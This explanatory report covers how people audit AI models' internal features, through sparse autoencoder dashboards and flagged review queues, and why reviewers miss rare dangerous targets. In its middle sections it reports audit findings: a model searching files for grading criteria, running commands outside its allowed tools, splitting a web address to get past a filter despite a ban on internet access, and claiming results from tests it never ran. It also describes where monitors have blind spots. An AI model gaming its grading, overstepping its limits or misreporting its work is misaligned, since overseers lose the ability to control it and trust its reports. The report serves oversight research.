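# Missed rare targets in human audits of AI model internals

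## What does a person do when auditing a model's features?

An auditor examines an AI model's internal calculations for signs of dangerous tendencies that its visible behavior might not reveal. In a common form of audit, software splits the model's internal activity into a large number of patterns, called features. A person then reads a page about each of a selected few and decides whether the feature suggests something like deception or sabotage. Many of these pages describe features for punctuation, file formats or ordinary subjects.

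Radiologists who read screening scans and officers who check baggage X-rays both look through many harmless images for a rare target. Psychologists have spent decades measuring how often such searchers miss the target and studying why. How far those results apply to people who audit AI models depends on what the auditors look at and what they have to decide.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

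A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, which hold the information the model has extracted from the text so far. An auditor wants to know what these numbers represent. The most obvious method is to look at the model's neurons, the individual units that produce the numbers, and check what activates each one. Researchers who tried this early on found neurons whose responses made no sense. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the most famous one, in an image model, reacted to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

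A feature is a direction in a model's internal activity, meaning a specific mixture of many neurons, that tends to be active when a certain concept or pattern is present. The usual reason given for looking for directions was that a network has to store more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and lets the concepts overlap.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that finds such directions without anyone naming the concepts beforehand. Write h for the list of activations at one token. In its standard form, the SAE first computes a strength for every feature:

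f = ReLU(W h + b)

Here W and b are numbers that training adjusts, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The SAE then rebuilds h as well as it can from the strengths alone:

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + b′

Each d is the direction that belongs to one feature. Training pushes down the sum

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The squared term is the error in rebuilding h. The other term grows with the total strength of the features, so the sum is lowest when only a few features are active at any one token, which is why the autoencoder is called "sparse". The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms.

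That sum doesn't measure meaning or danger. The SAE learns directions that help rebuild activations on its training text. A concept that rarely appears in that text adds little to the error, so it may get no feature at all. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) warns that SAE features can have unpredictable gaps in coverage. The features that the SAE does learn are numbered but not named, so somebody has to work out what, for example, feature 462980 represents.

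### One dashboard, element by element

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found feature 462980 in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from September 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the model, includes the feature's dashboard. A feature dashboard is a page showing one feature's strongest examples, its effect on output words and usually a short label.

A feature's strongest examples come from running the model over a large body of text, recording how active the feature is at every token, and keeping the passages where it is most active. For feature 462980, these passages contain false statements and made-up terms. The reader has to work out what the passages have in common. A reader who sees only these passages learns little about what activates the feature at moderate strength, which can be something different.

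The researchers calculate a feature's effect on output words. To choose its next token, a language model multiplies its last internal vector by a large table of numbers, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The researchers multiply the feature's direction alone by the same matrix and list the tokens that score highest. For feature 462980, the list includes "fake," "fraud" and "suspicious." The reader has guessed the feature's meaning from examples of text that activate it, and can check that guess against this list of words the feature makes more likely. The check is rough because the SAE was applied to the model's middle layer, and the multiplication skips everything the later layers would have done with the feature.

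A feature may also have an automated label, a short description written by a language model, usually based on the feature's strongest examples. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* points out that an SAE can have millions of features, far too many for people to interpret one by one. It presents a pipeline in which language models write the descriptions, along with five new techniques for scoring their quality. Scoring is needed because labels can be wrong. For feature 462980, a person replaced the automated label with "Fake or suspicious content."

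An auditor with enough time can weigh all three elements against each other, but one with a long list of features sees mostly labels and opens the full dashboard only when a label looks interesting. That auditor can therefore miss a dangerous feature with a dull label, having never looked at its examples.

### A ranked list: Claude Sonnet 4.5

The review of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was, to Anthropic's knowledge, the first pre-release audit of a frontier language model's internals. The researchers wanted to know what changed inside the model during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so they compared a snapshot from early in that stage with the finished model. They used one SAE for both, after checking that it worked about as well on snapshots other than the one it was trained on. They ran both versions on several sets of text, averaged each feature's activation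 over all the tokens, and ranked the features by how much that average rose from the early snapshot to the finished model.

The published result is a table of the ten features that rose most on each of six datasets, sixty entries in all. Four datasets contain scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave: a collection of synthetic "honeypots," a blackmail suite, and sets about research sabotage and financial crimes. The other two are a test of sycophancy and a set of random chat questions. People had rewritten the labels on thirteen entries, which covered five different features, and the other forty-seven had automated labels.

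Many of the features in the table are mundane. One for colons after field names in JSON, a common data format, appears on three of the four temptation lists. The list for random chat questions consists almost entirely of features for conversation formatting, such as the colon after the word "Human." But "Fake or suspicious content" ranks first on the lists for honeypots and research sabotage, third for financial crimes and fifth for blackmail. The blackmail list also includes features for machine-generated text in first place, "Rationalism and AI Safety" in second and fictional content in seventh.

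The researchers took this as evidence that the model had come to represent the test scenarios more strongly as artificial. On the honeypots, they had measured activity on the prompts alone, so the rise could not have come from the model's own remarks about being in a test. They then suppressed internal representations of this kind while the model worked, and in some scenarios it misbehaved more often. Even in the worst case, its measured misconduct did not exceed that of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Still, a person reading a list of labels had helped to show that the behavioral tests probably understated the model's misconduct somewhat.

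Anthropic reported that the analysis "surfaced no deception or secrecy-related features." It added that the experiments were "far from airtight" and that the absence of such features did not rule out actual deception.

That caveat matters a lot because of how the list was made. If a deception feature goes from zero to a strength of 10 on only one token in a thousand, its average rises by 0.01. A formatting feature that gains 0.1 on every tenth token rises by the same amount. Averaging over tokens thus favors features that become slightly more active in many places over features that matter at a few decisive moments. A deception feature that was already as strong in the early snapshot would not have risen at all. The published lists also include only ten features each, so even a reader who judged every entry correctly could not have caught a feature that the ranking left out.

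### A flagged queue: Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that the company offered only to a limited set of partners, describes a search seven months later that began instead with a list of concerns. These included reward hacking (getting a good score by cheating on the task), unsafe behavior, deception, awareness of evaluation, and distress. For each concept, an automated pipeline built pairs of contrasting texts and used them to find the matching SAE features. The researchers added features they had noticed in earlier investigations.

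From time to time they sampled transcripts of the model working on its post-training tasks. For each transcript, software recorded the highest activation that each chosen feature reached. Using the maximum avoids the averaging problem, because a single token is enough to raise it. The software flagged the transcript if this value was in the 99th percentile of a reference set of transcripts. So if the new transcripts resembled the reference set, each feature would flag about one in a hundred, whether or not anything was wrong with them.

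That still left many flagged transcripts, so Claude, Anthropic's own model, sorted them into clusters. The pipeline removed clusters where the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model only reading about deception or writing a story with a deceitful character. It then filtered the rest for notable or concerning behavior, and researchers read only the most concerning clusters. Those clusters were the review queue, the items that reach a human reviewer after any automated filtering.

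Anthropic published three of the many episodes found this way. In one, a feature labeled "strategic manipulation" became active while the model searched the file system for information about how its task would be scored. The model eventually found files that specified the grading criteria. In another, the model had a task to do in a web browser, concluded that its tools were inadequate, and opened the computer's application finder to run commands outside them. Features for "snooping and stealthy investigation" and "security bypass" were active as it did so.

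The remaining episode is harder to judge. The model had to make a code change that involved deleting files, but a bug in the training setup had left it without the deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. While it considered doing this, a feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. The solution was valid and the model hadn't caused the bug, but Anthropic treated the episode as a possible concern because rewarding it might teach the model to ignore implied restrictions. Someone auditing such a case has the feature's label, some examples, a list of output words and the transcript, and must decide whether to class it as dangerous or harmless.

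In this arrangement, the reader judges the model's conduct and uses dashboards as supporting evidence, whereas the reader of the Sonnet 4.5 table judged features. Items in the queue are also far more likely to be worth reading than items in a raw list of features. However, no feature is monitored for a danger that nobody put on the list of worries, and a cluster wrongly classified as fiction is removed before a person sees it.

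### Practice in late 2026

Since then, people have worked less directly with the raw dashboard. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) describes monitoring with probes, simple detectors that each score activations for one concept chosen in advance. The company ran its probes on every transcript during most of post-training. Claude again did the clustering and filtering, and people read the most concerning instances.

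The same system card reports that researchers could not use SAEs to measure "grader awareness," the model's recognition that something will score its work, although other methods detected it. They suspected that either their SAEs lacked the relevant features or their procedure for interpreting features was inadequate. More careful reading of feature dashboards would not by itself solve either problem, because the relevant dashboard would either not exist or be one that nobody could interpret.

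A tool that describes a model's internal activity in sentences did pick up the missed target. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that one copy of the model turns an activation into a short text, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards texts that allow an accurate rebuild. This appeals to auditors because the output of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes a trained researcher to interpret, while a sentence takes less expertise. During one test in June, the model's instructions forbade direct internet access. The model wrote that it would just see whether the network was reachable, then split a web address into fragments that would get past a filter. The tool's text for those fragments included the phrase "string concatenation trick to bypass URL filter." Such texts can also be wrong, sometimes inventing details that appear nowhere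 in the transcript, so Anthropic's researchers look for recurring themes and independent confirmation.

By September, models were doing most of this work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes how Claude investigated transcripts that behavioral monitoring had already flagged. Claude used the sentence-producing tool to look for places where the model's internal state differed from what it wrote, then clustered its findings into patterns of behavior, which humans reviewed. In one coding session, the model wrote that one of its strategies "wins decisively" in its test runs. It had never run any tests, and the tool's texts for those tokens described it as inventing the experiment.

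*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published in December, describes how the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team shifted over the year. The team had long tried to explain fully how neural networks work by breaking them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to research that can help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that more of the models' thinking is missing from their written reasoning, which makes it more urgent to monitor activations directly. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar shift a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems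 it could directly help solve.

Even so, dashboards are not obsolete. Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes work on a new kind of SAE. Other researchers want to drop SAEs and return to neurons. Cammarata now argues that the cat-and-car neuron misled the field and that most neurons, even in very large models, are understandable as they stand. If that is right, auditors would look at neurons instead of SAE features, but the page for each would be much the same. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) selects neurons by the passages that activate them most, automated descriptions and their contributions to the output, all of which are elements of a feature dashboard. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search does the selecting.

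### Hits, misses and false alarms

For each item, whether it is a feature, a transcript or a cluster of findings, the reviewer decides whether to report it or move on. Reporting a true target is a hit, and passing one over is a miss. Reporting a harmless item is a false alarm, and passing one over is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of true targets that the reviewer reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the reviewer reports.

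Neither rate means much alone, because a reviewer who reports everything has a perfect hit rate but is useless. Psychologists therefore use both rates to calculate separate measures of skill and caution. They assume that each item gives the reviewer some amount of evidence of danger, and that the reviewer reports any item whose evidence exceeds a cutoff. The amount of evidence follows a bell curve for true targets and another for harmless items, and it is higher on average for true targets.

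Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations, and it measures how well the reviewer can tell targets from non-targets:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The criterion, c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between the curves. It measures how much evidence the reviewer demands, and a higher value means more caution about reporting:

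c = −0.5 [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. A rate of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1, and 2.3% gives about −2.

Suppose two reviewers each go through the same 1,000 dashboards, of which 20 show dangerous features. The numbers are invented.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits (of 20 dangerous features) | 10 | 17 |
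| Misses | 10 | 3 |
| False alarms (of 980 harmless features) | 22 | 156 |
| d′ | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| c | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Reviewer A's hit rate is 50%, so its z is 0. The false-alarm rate is 22 in 980, or 2.2%, with a z of −2.0. Hence d′ = 0 − (−2.0) = 2.0 and c = −0.5 × (0 − 2.0) = 1.0. Reviewer B has the same sensitivity, so B is no better at reading dashboards. B misses far fewer dangerous features because B reports on weaker evidence, which also produces about seven times as many false alarms for somebody to follow up. A clearer dashboard would raise d′ for both reviewers, while an instruction to report anything doubtful would move A toward B without changing d′.

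To calculate any of this, one has to know which items are true targets. The researchers who examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not know, and in a real audit nobody does. If a list contains no deception features, the model may have none, or the ranking or the readers may have missed them. Measuring the hit rate requires putting planted targets, items already known to be dangerous, into the review queue and counting how many of them the reviewers report.

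## How rare are dangerous features among the ones a reviewer sees?

Prevalence, the share of reviewed items that are true targets, depends on the stage of review. A reviewer who opened dashboards at random from an SAE's whole dictionary, meaning all the features it has learned, would almost never see a dangerous feature. A reviewer whose queue software has already filtered should see more of them, and a second reviewer who checks only what the first one flagged should see more still. An experiment on missed targets is most informative for an auditor when its targets are about as rare as the auditor's, so each of the three prevalences needs its own estimate.

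### Counts from real dictionaries

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In the largest, 65% of the features were "dead" (never active in a sample of 10 million tokens), which left about 12 million working features. The researchers mostly searched for safety-relevant features by giving the model text on a topic and looking at which features became active, so they never counted the safety-relevant features in the whole dictionary.

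*Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a count. It catalogued 1,758 safety-related features in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, or 1.7% of the 102,400 features in its dictionaries. Each of five layers had a dictionary of 20,480 features. To find the safety-related ones, the researchers took texts containing a risky concept and had a language model rewrite each one without it. They kept a feature if more than 75% of the texts that activated it contained the concept and it was active on more than 20% of the texts containing the concept.

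The 1.7% doesn't carry over to other dictionaries. Weng and colleagues trained their SAEs on material about politics, pornography, violence and terrorism, which presumably produced more features for those subjects than ordinary text would. The count also depended heavily on how many features were allowed to be active at once. With the same model, layer and dictionary size, a limit of 20 active features yielded 366 safety-related features, a limit of 200 yielded 1,160, and a limit of 2,000 yielded none, so the share ranged from zero to 5.7%.

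Another way to cut down the list is to look only at what differs between two models. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) presents a method for doing this from its Fellows program, published in March. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, give the details. A crosscoder is a kind of SAE that learns a single dictionary for two models. Theirs had 131,072 features and reserved 5% of them for each model alone. They compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and narrowed the reserved features down in steps:

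| | Qwen only | Llama only |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved features | 6,553 | 6,553 |
| Not dead | 5,929 | 5,178 |
| Label passed an accuracy test | 5,129 | 4,133 |
| Flagged by Claude Opus 4.1 | 251 | 351 |
| Presented as having a clear effect on behavior | 4 | 1 |

The researchers checked for an effect by steering, which means amplifying or suppressing a feature while the model runs and seeing how its answers change. The five features in the last row concern pro-government Chinese narratives and American superiority. They make up less than 1% of the 602 flagged features, but they are the clearest cases, not a complete count of the features that matter. Most of the reserved features had nothing to do with risk. A random sample of those that scored highest for being exclusive to one model included features for hiking trails, leap years and dowries. Anthropic warns that one comparison can produce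 thousands of features, and that only a small fraction may reflect meaningful risks.

### Why "safety-related" is much wider than "dangerous"

Jiralerspong and Bricken asked Claude to flag any feature related to potentially harmful content or behavior. Their instructions included a feature for advice to give up gluten, dairy or sugar as an example of a harmful one. Of the 602 features flagged under this broad definition, 187 concerned sexual content, 156 violence, 86 hacking and only 14 psychological manipulation. An auditor looking for signs that a model deceives its users or sabotages their work would have to read through hundreds of features about subjects the model merely recognizes.

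The Safe-SAIL catalogue has the same limitation. It covers pornography, politics, violence and terror, but not deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. Weng and colleagues list deceptive alignment among the subjects still to be added. The true share of dangerous features could therefore be higher than 1.7%, because the catalogue left out some of the dangers that worry auditors most.

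A feature for deception is not necessarily dangerous. Templeton and colleagues found features for manipulation, secrecy and treacherous turns, and warned against reading much into their existence. A model trained on many stories about betrayal will represent betrayal, even if it never deceives anyone itself. The text that most strongly activates the "treacherous turns" feature includes complaints about online platforms that bring in advertising once they dominate their market.

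Some alarming features help keep a model safe. When someone asked Claude 3 Sonnet how to make methamphetamine, the feature that contributed most to the word "cannot" in its refusal was one for drugs, theft, slurs and violence. Weng and colleagues report that their model refused an English request about selling a child for sex while features for sexual exploitation and trafficking were active. For the request in Hindi, one of those features fell from 0.62 to zero, others weakened, and the model gave a harmful answer. This single case doesn't prove that the missing activity caused the answer, but an auditor who treated every trafficking feature as a danger would have judged the refusal more dangerous than the harmful answer.

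A dangerous feature is one that contributes to harmful behavior by the model itself. To identify one, a researcher has to know when it activates and how it affects the model's behavior, and none of these projects established that for every feature in a dictionary. The true prevalence of dangerous features is therefore unknown, and in a well-behaved model it could be zero.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented because nobody knows the real ones. Suppose a dictionary has 1,000,000 features, of which 100 are dangerous. An automated filter keeps 90% of the dangerous features and 1% of the rest. A reviewer then checks every remaining feature, with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%.

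| | Items | Dangerous | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dictionary | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.01% |
| Review queue | 10,089 | 90 | 0.9% |
| Reader's flags | 1,072 | 72 | 7% |

The filter passes 90 dangerous features and 9,999 harmless ones. The reader catches 72 of the 90 and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so roughly 14 of every 15 flags are mistaken. The reader is still reasonably good at telling the two kinds apart, since the hit and false-alarm rates give a d′ of about 2.1, slightly better than that of the two invented reviewers described earlier. False alarms outnumber hits because the queue holds 111 harmless features for every dangerous one.

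It is easier to see what each step contributes by using odds, the number of dangerous items divided by the number of harmless ones. A step that keeps a share H of the dangerous items and a share F of the harmless ones changes the odds as follows:

new odds = old odds × H / F

The filter multiplies the odds by 0.90 / 0.01 = 90, and the reader multiplies them by 0.80 / 0.10 = 8. Most of the improvement comes from the filter, so the result depends heavily on how many harmless features it lets through. In the comparison of Llama and Qwen, Claude flagged 6.5% of the features with acceptable labels, and nearly all of those were probably harmless in the sense used here. A filter that passed 6.5% of the harmless features would leave a queue of about 65,000 items, 0.14% of them dangerous.

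A reviewer can't tell how many dangerous features there are from the length of the queue or the number of flags. If the dictionary held 10 dangerous features instead of 100, the queue would shrink only from 10,089 items to 10,009, and the expected number of flags would fall from 1,072 to 1,007. The number of flags would fall just as much if the reader's false-alarm rate dropped from 10% to about 9.4%. Somebody has to investigate the flags to learn how many are real, and even that won't find the 28 dangerous features that the filter or the reader missed.

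The example also assumes that the reader's hit rate stays at 80% however rare the targets are, which experiments on visual search contradict.

### Dangers that no dashboard shows

The filter and the reader can only find what the dictionary contains. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing. As a rough rule, a dictionary with N working features had an even chance of including a concept that appeared about once in N tokens. To have an even chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, a dictionary would need around a billion working features, about eighty times as many as theirs had. The model can still represent such a concept by combining several features, but each of those might look harmless on its own dashboard.

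Jiralerspong and Bricken have evidence that an SAE can lack a close match for behavior that an auditor would care about. Using a method that needs no SAE, they found directions in Llama that made it act evil, flatter the user or make things up. They compared these directions with all 131,072 SAE features by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The best matches were 0.35 for evil, 0.38 for flattery and 0.26 for making things up. The three features closest to making things up had labels about formal writing, corporate or legal language, and numbered lists, so a reviewer could examine all three dashboards carefully and have no reason to report any of them.

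Chance also affects which features exist. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their crosscoder three times with different random starting values. A broad feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared every time, but the features for American exceptionalism, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending were each missing from one run.

A concept can also be spread over several features. Templeton and colleagues found a single feature for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary and eleven more specific ones in their largest. This does little harm if a reader can recognize the pieces. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe a worse variant, in which a general feature fails to activate where it should and a more specific feature activates instead. They trained a simple detector to read a word's first letter from a model's activations, then looked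 for words that the detector got right but the matching SAE feature missed. One feature seemed to mean "starts with S" and was active on most such words, but not on "short". A feature for the word "short" also carried the information about its first letter.

The sparsity penalty in an SAE causes absorption, because the penalty is lower when one feature is active for "short" than when two are, and the SAE can rebuild the activations equally well either way. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested, and more of it in SAEs that were larger or allowed fewer active features. If deception features are absorbed the way first-letter features are, a deception feature could fail to activate in one setting, such as reporting test results, while a feature with a dull label about test results activates instead. Whether this happens is uncertain,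 because the measurements are about first letters. *Tree SAE*, published in May 2026, still uses the same first-letter test.

Even where the right feature exists, its label can mislead. Weng and colleagues tested labels by having a language model predict from the label alone where a feature would be active, then correlating the predictions with its actual activity. They considered a label meaningful to people if the correlation was above 0.2. 80% of the labels written by DeepSeek-R1 passed, compared with 72% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 43% for QwQ-32B. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may write better labels.

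A label can also describe a feature's examples correctly and still miss what the feature does. The automated label for the Communist Party feature in Qwen mentioned Chinese human rights issues, political dissent and the persecution of activists, which sounds like a feature for news reports. When Jiralerspong and Bricken suppressed the feature, Qwen answered questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre that it normally refuses, and when they amplified it, Qwen produced propaganda. Discovering this required steering, which the basic dashboard doesn't include.

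Checking labels for accuracy also excludes some working features. In the Llama and Qwen comparison, 1,845 dropped out because their labels failed the test. The researchers acknowledge that these features may still represent real patterns that are hard to put into words.

Finally, tests of labels may not cover moderate activity, for which the strongest examples are a poor guide. Jiralerspong and Bricken's pipeline wrote each label from the ten passages that activated the feature most, then tested it on ten such passages mixed with ten random ones. The average score was about 88%. The test excluded moderate activations by design, so a label could pass while being wrong about most of the text on which the feature is active. In Templeton and colleagues' features for bias, the strongest examples were often openly racist, while weaker activity sometimes went with more subtle discrimination. A reader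 who saw only the strongest examples might decide that the feature just recognizes hate speech. However, the researchers point out that the largest activations have the most influence on the model's behavior, and they doubt that very weak ones mean much.

None of these losses would appear in the reader's results. Suppose the model in the worked example had 50 more dangerous concepts with no usable feature. The reader would still have a hit rate of 80% and find 72 dangerous features, but those would be 48% of the model's 150 dangers instead of 72% of 100. Planting known dangerous dashboards in the queue would not reveal the missing concepts, because a planted dashboard requires a feature that somebody has already found and understood.

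## How much more often do people miss rare targets, and why?

When targets become rare, people miss a larger share of them, even if the targets look the same. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

### Searches in the laboratory and in a phone game

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner drew attention to the effect in 2005 with *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*. Volunteers searched computer displays that somewhat resembled airport baggage scans. They missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, but 30% when only one display in a hundred did.

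Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, ran a similar experiment. Twenty young adults looked for a tool, such as a hammer or a drill, among gray, slightly blurred pictures of toys, fruit, clothing and birds. Each person judged 200 displays with a tool in 50% of them, 200 with a tool in 10%, and 1,000 with a tool in 2%. Ten participants could take back an answer after giving it. The ten who could not missed 10% of the tools at 50% prevalence, 19% at 10% and 31% at 2%. Their miss rate rose even though a message before each batch had told them how common tools would be, and the instructions had warned them not to answer "absent" automatically.

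An auditor's targets may be much rarer than 2%. Few experiments test targets that rare, because a volunteer would have to judge thousands of displays to see a few targets. Mitroff and Biggs (2013), in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, avoided this problem by analyzing millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a phone game whose players search bags for illegal items. Of the 78 illegal items in the game, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted these only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The hit rate rose with the logarithm of an item's frequency, so going from 0.1% to 1% helped about as much as going from 1% to 10% would. Frequency accounted for 92% of the variation in hit rates.

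That is a large gap, but some of it may have other causes. The rare and common items were different objects. If the rare ones were also harder to recognize, or if players had never learned what they looked like, players would have missed them more often even if they had appeared as often as the common ones. The laboratory experiments avoid this problem by using the same kinds of target at every prevalence. The game also measured how rare each item was, rather than how rare targets were overall. A player could find illegal items quite often and still almost never see a particular one.

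### Radiologists and airport officers

Students who press keys for course credit might be less careful than professionals whose mistakes can kill someone. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested breast radiologists during their normal work, where targets are rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers for every 1,000 women screened in North America.

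The researchers chose 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 from women who had remained free of it for at least two years. Over nine months, they added these under fictitious names to the workload of a hospital practice with 14 radiologists. Each mammogram went to a single radiologist, and each radiologist saw about eight. No radiologist reported recognizing an inserted case. The additions raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours, where the prevalence was 50%.

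The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. The 15 cancers missed in the clinic were all detectable. All six laboratory readers found seven of them, and each of the other eight was found by at least one reader. The false-alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance.

This is probably the most important single experiment for anyone who audits rare dangers, because the readers were experts doing their real job. But the two settings differed in more than prevalence, since a patient was waiting for the result only in the clinic. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists would, if anything, have tried harder there. That seems right, but in the laboratory they could call a mammogram suspicious without sending a healthy woman for more tests, and this alone might lead to more reports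 and fewer misses. A cleaner design is hard to imagine, because radiologists would notice at once if half their patients had cancer, and reaching a prevalence near 1% in a laboratory would take thousands of normal mammograms.

*Prevalence Effects in Newly Trained Airport Checkpoint Screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found that trained airport officers also missed more threats when threats were rare. However, the officers received feedback on their answers only during a short block in which threats were common, so the comparison mixes the effects of prevalence and feedback.

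### How misses can rise while accuracy stays the same

In *Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment* (2003), Gur, Rockette and colleagues varied the prevalence of disease in sets of medical images and measured no significant change in how accurately radiologists detected it. Whether this contradicts the results above depends on what "accurately" means.

Gur and colleagues measured accuracy with the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. To draw one, a researcher plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every cutoff a reader might use, from reporting almost nothing to reporting almost everything. The area under the curve is 0.5 for a reader who guesses and 1 for a perfect one. If the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, the area depends only on d′, the distance between them:

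area = Φ(d′ / √2)

Φ converts a position on the standard bell curve into the share of the curve below it. The invented reviewers A and B have the same d′, so each has an area under the ROC curve of 0.92, although A is far more cautious about reporting a target. If a radiologist went from B's level of caution to A's when disease became rare, they would miss more than three times as many cancers, but the area would stay the same.

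In 2008, Gur and colleagues reanalyzed their data and found that readers' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence. Evans and colleagues point out that this would be expected if the readers had moved their cutoff. So the 2003 result is compatible with a low-prevalence effect but doesn't demonstrate one.

An experiment on expectations had a similar outcome. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, 22 radiologists read the same set of 30 chest images twice. Half of the images were abnormal. Before each reading, the researchers told the radiologists how many abnormal images to expect, or in one case told them nothing. The ROC analysis showed no significant effect, but the radiologists' eye movements changed. However, the lowest number the researchers gave was 9 in 30, which is far from rare.

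When a paper reports both misses and false alarms, the formulas for d′ and c can separate a change in skill from a change in caution. The values in the last two columns below are approximate because they are calculated from average rates.

| Task | Prevalence | Misses | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tools | 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| Finding tools | 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 |
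| Mammograms, laboratory | 50% | 12% | 27% | 1.8 | −0.3 |
| Mammograms, clinic | about 1% | 30% | 20% | 1.4 | 0.2 |

For the ten people in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment who could not correct their answers, sensitivity stayed the same and the criterion rose. Misses tripled, and false alarms fell to less than a tenth of their earlier rate.

The mammogram results are harder to interpret because the radiologists were more cautious in the clinic but also had a lower d′ there. If d′ had stayed at 1.8, a false-alarm rate of 20% would have come with about 17% misses instead of 30%. With only 50 mammograms of each kind, the drop in d′ could easily be chance. Alternatively, the radiologists may have read somewhat less well when busy than in a quiet room, in which case rarity would not explain all the additional misses.

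### What the best cutoff would be

It is reasonable to be more cautious about reporting a target when targets are rare. Evans and colleagues mention flying saucers. Someone who thinks they have just seen one has good reason to doubt it. Signal detection theory gives a way to calculate how much doubt is appropriate.

Let x be the amount of evidence an item gives, measured from the midpoint between the two bell curves. The curve for targets then has its center at d′/2 and the curve for harmless items at −d′/2. Leaving out a constant that both share, their heights at x are

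targets: exp[−(x − d′/2)² / 2]

harmless items: exp[−(x + d′/2)² / 2]

Dividing the height for targets by the height for harmless items cancels the squares and leaves exp(d′x). This ratio is how many times likelier the evidence would be from a target than from a harmless item. If p is the prevalence, an item is more likely to be a target than not when

p × exp(d′x) > 1 − p

A reviewer who wants as many correct answers as possible, and therefore treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, should report exactly those items. Taking logarithms gives the cutoff:

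c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

At a prevalence of 50%, the logarithm is zero, so the best cutoff lies midway between the curves. With a d′ of 2, the reviewer misses 16% of the targets. At a prevalence of 1% and the same d′, (1 − p)/p is 99, its logarithm is 4.6, and c is 2.3. The average target has an x of 1, so the reviewer reports a target only if its x is at least 1.3 standard deviations above that average. About 90% of targets fall below this cutoff and are missed.

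In a queue of 1,000 items with 10 targets, this reviewer would find one target, and would raise about one false alarm every two queues. About 99.05% of the answers would be right, but someone who reported nothing would be right 99% of the time, so accuracy is the wrong goal for this kind of search.

Suppose instead that a miss is M times as bad as a false alarm. The same argument then gives

c = ln[(1 − p) / (pM)] / d′

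If M is 99 and the prevalence is 1%, the two numbers cancel and the cutoff returns to zero. The reviewer again misses 16% of targets, but also raises about 157 false alarms among the 990 harmless items. Whether a given miss rate is too high therefore depends on how bad the consequences of a miss are compared with those of a false alarm, which is a judgment that experiments on eyesight can't provide.

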